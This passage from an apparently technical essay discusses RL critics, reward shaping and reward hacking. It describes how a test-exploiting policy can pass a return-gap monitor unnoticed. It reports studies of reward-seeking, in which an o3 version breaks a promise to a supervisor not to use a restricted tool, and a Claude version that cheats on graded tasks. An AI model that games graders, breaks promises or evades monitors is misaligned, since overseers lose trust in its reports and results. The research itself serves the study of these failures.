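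The critic could not have predicted the exploit because its training data contained no examples of it. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that each policy update changes the data used for the next one, and that bootstrapping lets errors in value estimates accumulate. A critic's predictions are reliable only for situations the policy visits often. If exploits later make up nearly all attempts, the critic also stops receiving new data about legitimate attempts, and the policy may exploit the critic's errors, as with the runaway cost critic.

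When the global reward is imperfect, separation can do harm, because the shaping signal may be what keeps the policy from exploiting that reward. Suppose the exploit is unusual under a reference model, and a drift penalty subtracts 0.1 on each of six steps, starting with the choice itself. The exploit's shaped return is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, below the honest option's 0.6, and the update with a matched critic favours the honest option at every $\lambda$. With a global-reward critic, later penalties count for less. At $\lambda = 0.95$ they add up to about 0.53, enough to outweigh the exploit's lead of 0.4. At $\lambda = 0.5$ they add up to only 0.20, and the update favours the exploit. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore removes the protection against the exploit, whereas in the two-path example it protected the designer's goal.

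A constraint on the global return has the same weakness. EIPO's reference policy, trained on $R$ alone, would learn the exploit and earn 1. The main policy would earn only 0.6, so the multiplier $\alpha$ would rise. Once $\alpha$ passed 0.5, the exploit would be the better choice despite the penalty. Before choosing any design that prioritizes the global reward, a designer has to judge whether that reward is more trustworthy than the shaping signal.

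### The return gap as a warning sign

A designer who has critics for both the shaped and the global reward can compare their predictions at the start of an episode. If both are accurate, the gap is

$$V_{R+F}(s_0) - V_R(s_0) = V_F(s_0),$$

the shaping signal that the policy expects to collect. With one critic per reward, the shaping critic predicts it directly.

The size of the gap means little by itself, since an agent also earns a lot of reward from a useful hint early in training. A gap that grows while the predicted global return falls is worrying. The table compares the two-path example with the programming example. In the two-path example, the share of episodes on path B rises from 50% to 90%. In the programming example, the share of exploits rises from 0 to 50%, and every attempt also earns a shaping bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting.

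| What the policy is learning | Predicted global return | Return gap | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| To collect shaping bonuses | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 1.08 | 0.5 → 0.1 |
| To exploit the tests | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 0.3 |

The gap can be used to detect the pursuit of bonuses but not the exploit, because the error $E$ is part of both critics' predictions and cancels in the subtraction. The gap would change only if the shaping signal treated exploits and honest attempts differently, as the drift penalty does. The programming run would look like a success to anyone watching these two numbers.

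For potential-based signals, the gap equals $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the policy does. If the gap grows for the same starting state while the potential stays fixed, at least one critic is wrong or the shaping code has a bug.

Gao and colleagues used a related gap, between the proxy and gold scores, to measure how far the policy had exploited the proxy. That gap could reveal errors in the reward because the gold model took no part in training the policy. The gap between two critics has no such independent standard. It also adds little to what can be learned more simply by recording the sums of $R$ and $F$ separately in each completed episode. The critics can give an estimate before a long episode ends, but that estimate can lag behind a quickly changing policy.

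*RightDiff* (2026) shows that a measured return can miss a decline in the quality of a model's explanations. It trained models to judge which of two answers is better and explain why. One version earned reward only for picking the right winner, while the other also earned reward for identifying the differences that mattered. Over 200 training steps, both reached similar scores for picking winners, but the researchers scored the explanations separately and found that the first version's steadily got worse. A critic trained on that version's outcome reward could have predicted it perfectly without detecting the decline.

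### The critic's target and the policy's goals

Even a perfect global reward would not determine what the policy learns to pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right. During training, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so a critic would have predicted the same return for both.

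Language models can learn a more general substitute, which is to do whatever they believe will score well. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, because a model can hack by skipping difficult tests out of habit, with no notion of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as good behaviour scores well.

To measure it, they changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. If $f$ is a behaviour, $G$ the grader and $D$ the developer, the measure is

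$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where the subscripts show what each party supposedly prefers. A model that ignores the grader and follows the developer would have a negative gap.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job. The later version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For the earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The tendency to side with the grader on questions of coding style also rose during training, though by different amounts in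 different tests.

A model may also apply what it learns only in some settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly flawed tasks. This version cheated on other graded tasks but refused harmful requests from ordinary users as reliably as the normal version did. The researchers could get it to comply with harmful requests when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

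Recent theory concerns why such traits spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. Suppose a small update multiplies the probability of each answer to a prompt by $e^{\eta \hat A}$, where $\hat A$ is its advantage and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The average of any trait $z$ changes by about

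$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[z] \approx \eta\, \text{Cov}(z, \hat A).$$

A trait therefore spreads if it tends to occur in answers with high advantages, whether or not it caused those advantages. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked the changes in models trained with GRPO.

This formula also shows what a different critic could change. If half the answers mention the grader and have an average advantage of +0.2, and the others average −0.2, the covariance is 0.1. A critic that serves only as a baseline shifts all advantages equally and leaves the covariance at 0.1, so on average it doesn't affect which traits spread. Below $\lambda = 1$, a global-reward critic gives delayed bonuses less credit, so traits that earn them should spread more slowly, but traits that raise the global reward, including reward-seeking, would still spread.

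Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause when a misaligned trait spreads. One possible pressure is the variety of training tasks. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is rare at the start. If real models behave the same way, the variety of training tasks may affect a policy's goals more than the choice of critic does.

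None of these studies varied the reward that a critic predicts, and none of the experiments on separate critics tested which goals the trained agents pursued in new situations. A simple test would be to add a bonus for moving right to the coin agent's reward, train some agents with a matched critic and others with a global-reward critic, and then put the coin on the left. If agents with the global-reward critic went to the coin more often, separation would have affected the goal they learned as well as their score in training. Separation could not fully solve the problem, though, because the original agent learned to run right when trained on the coin reward alone.
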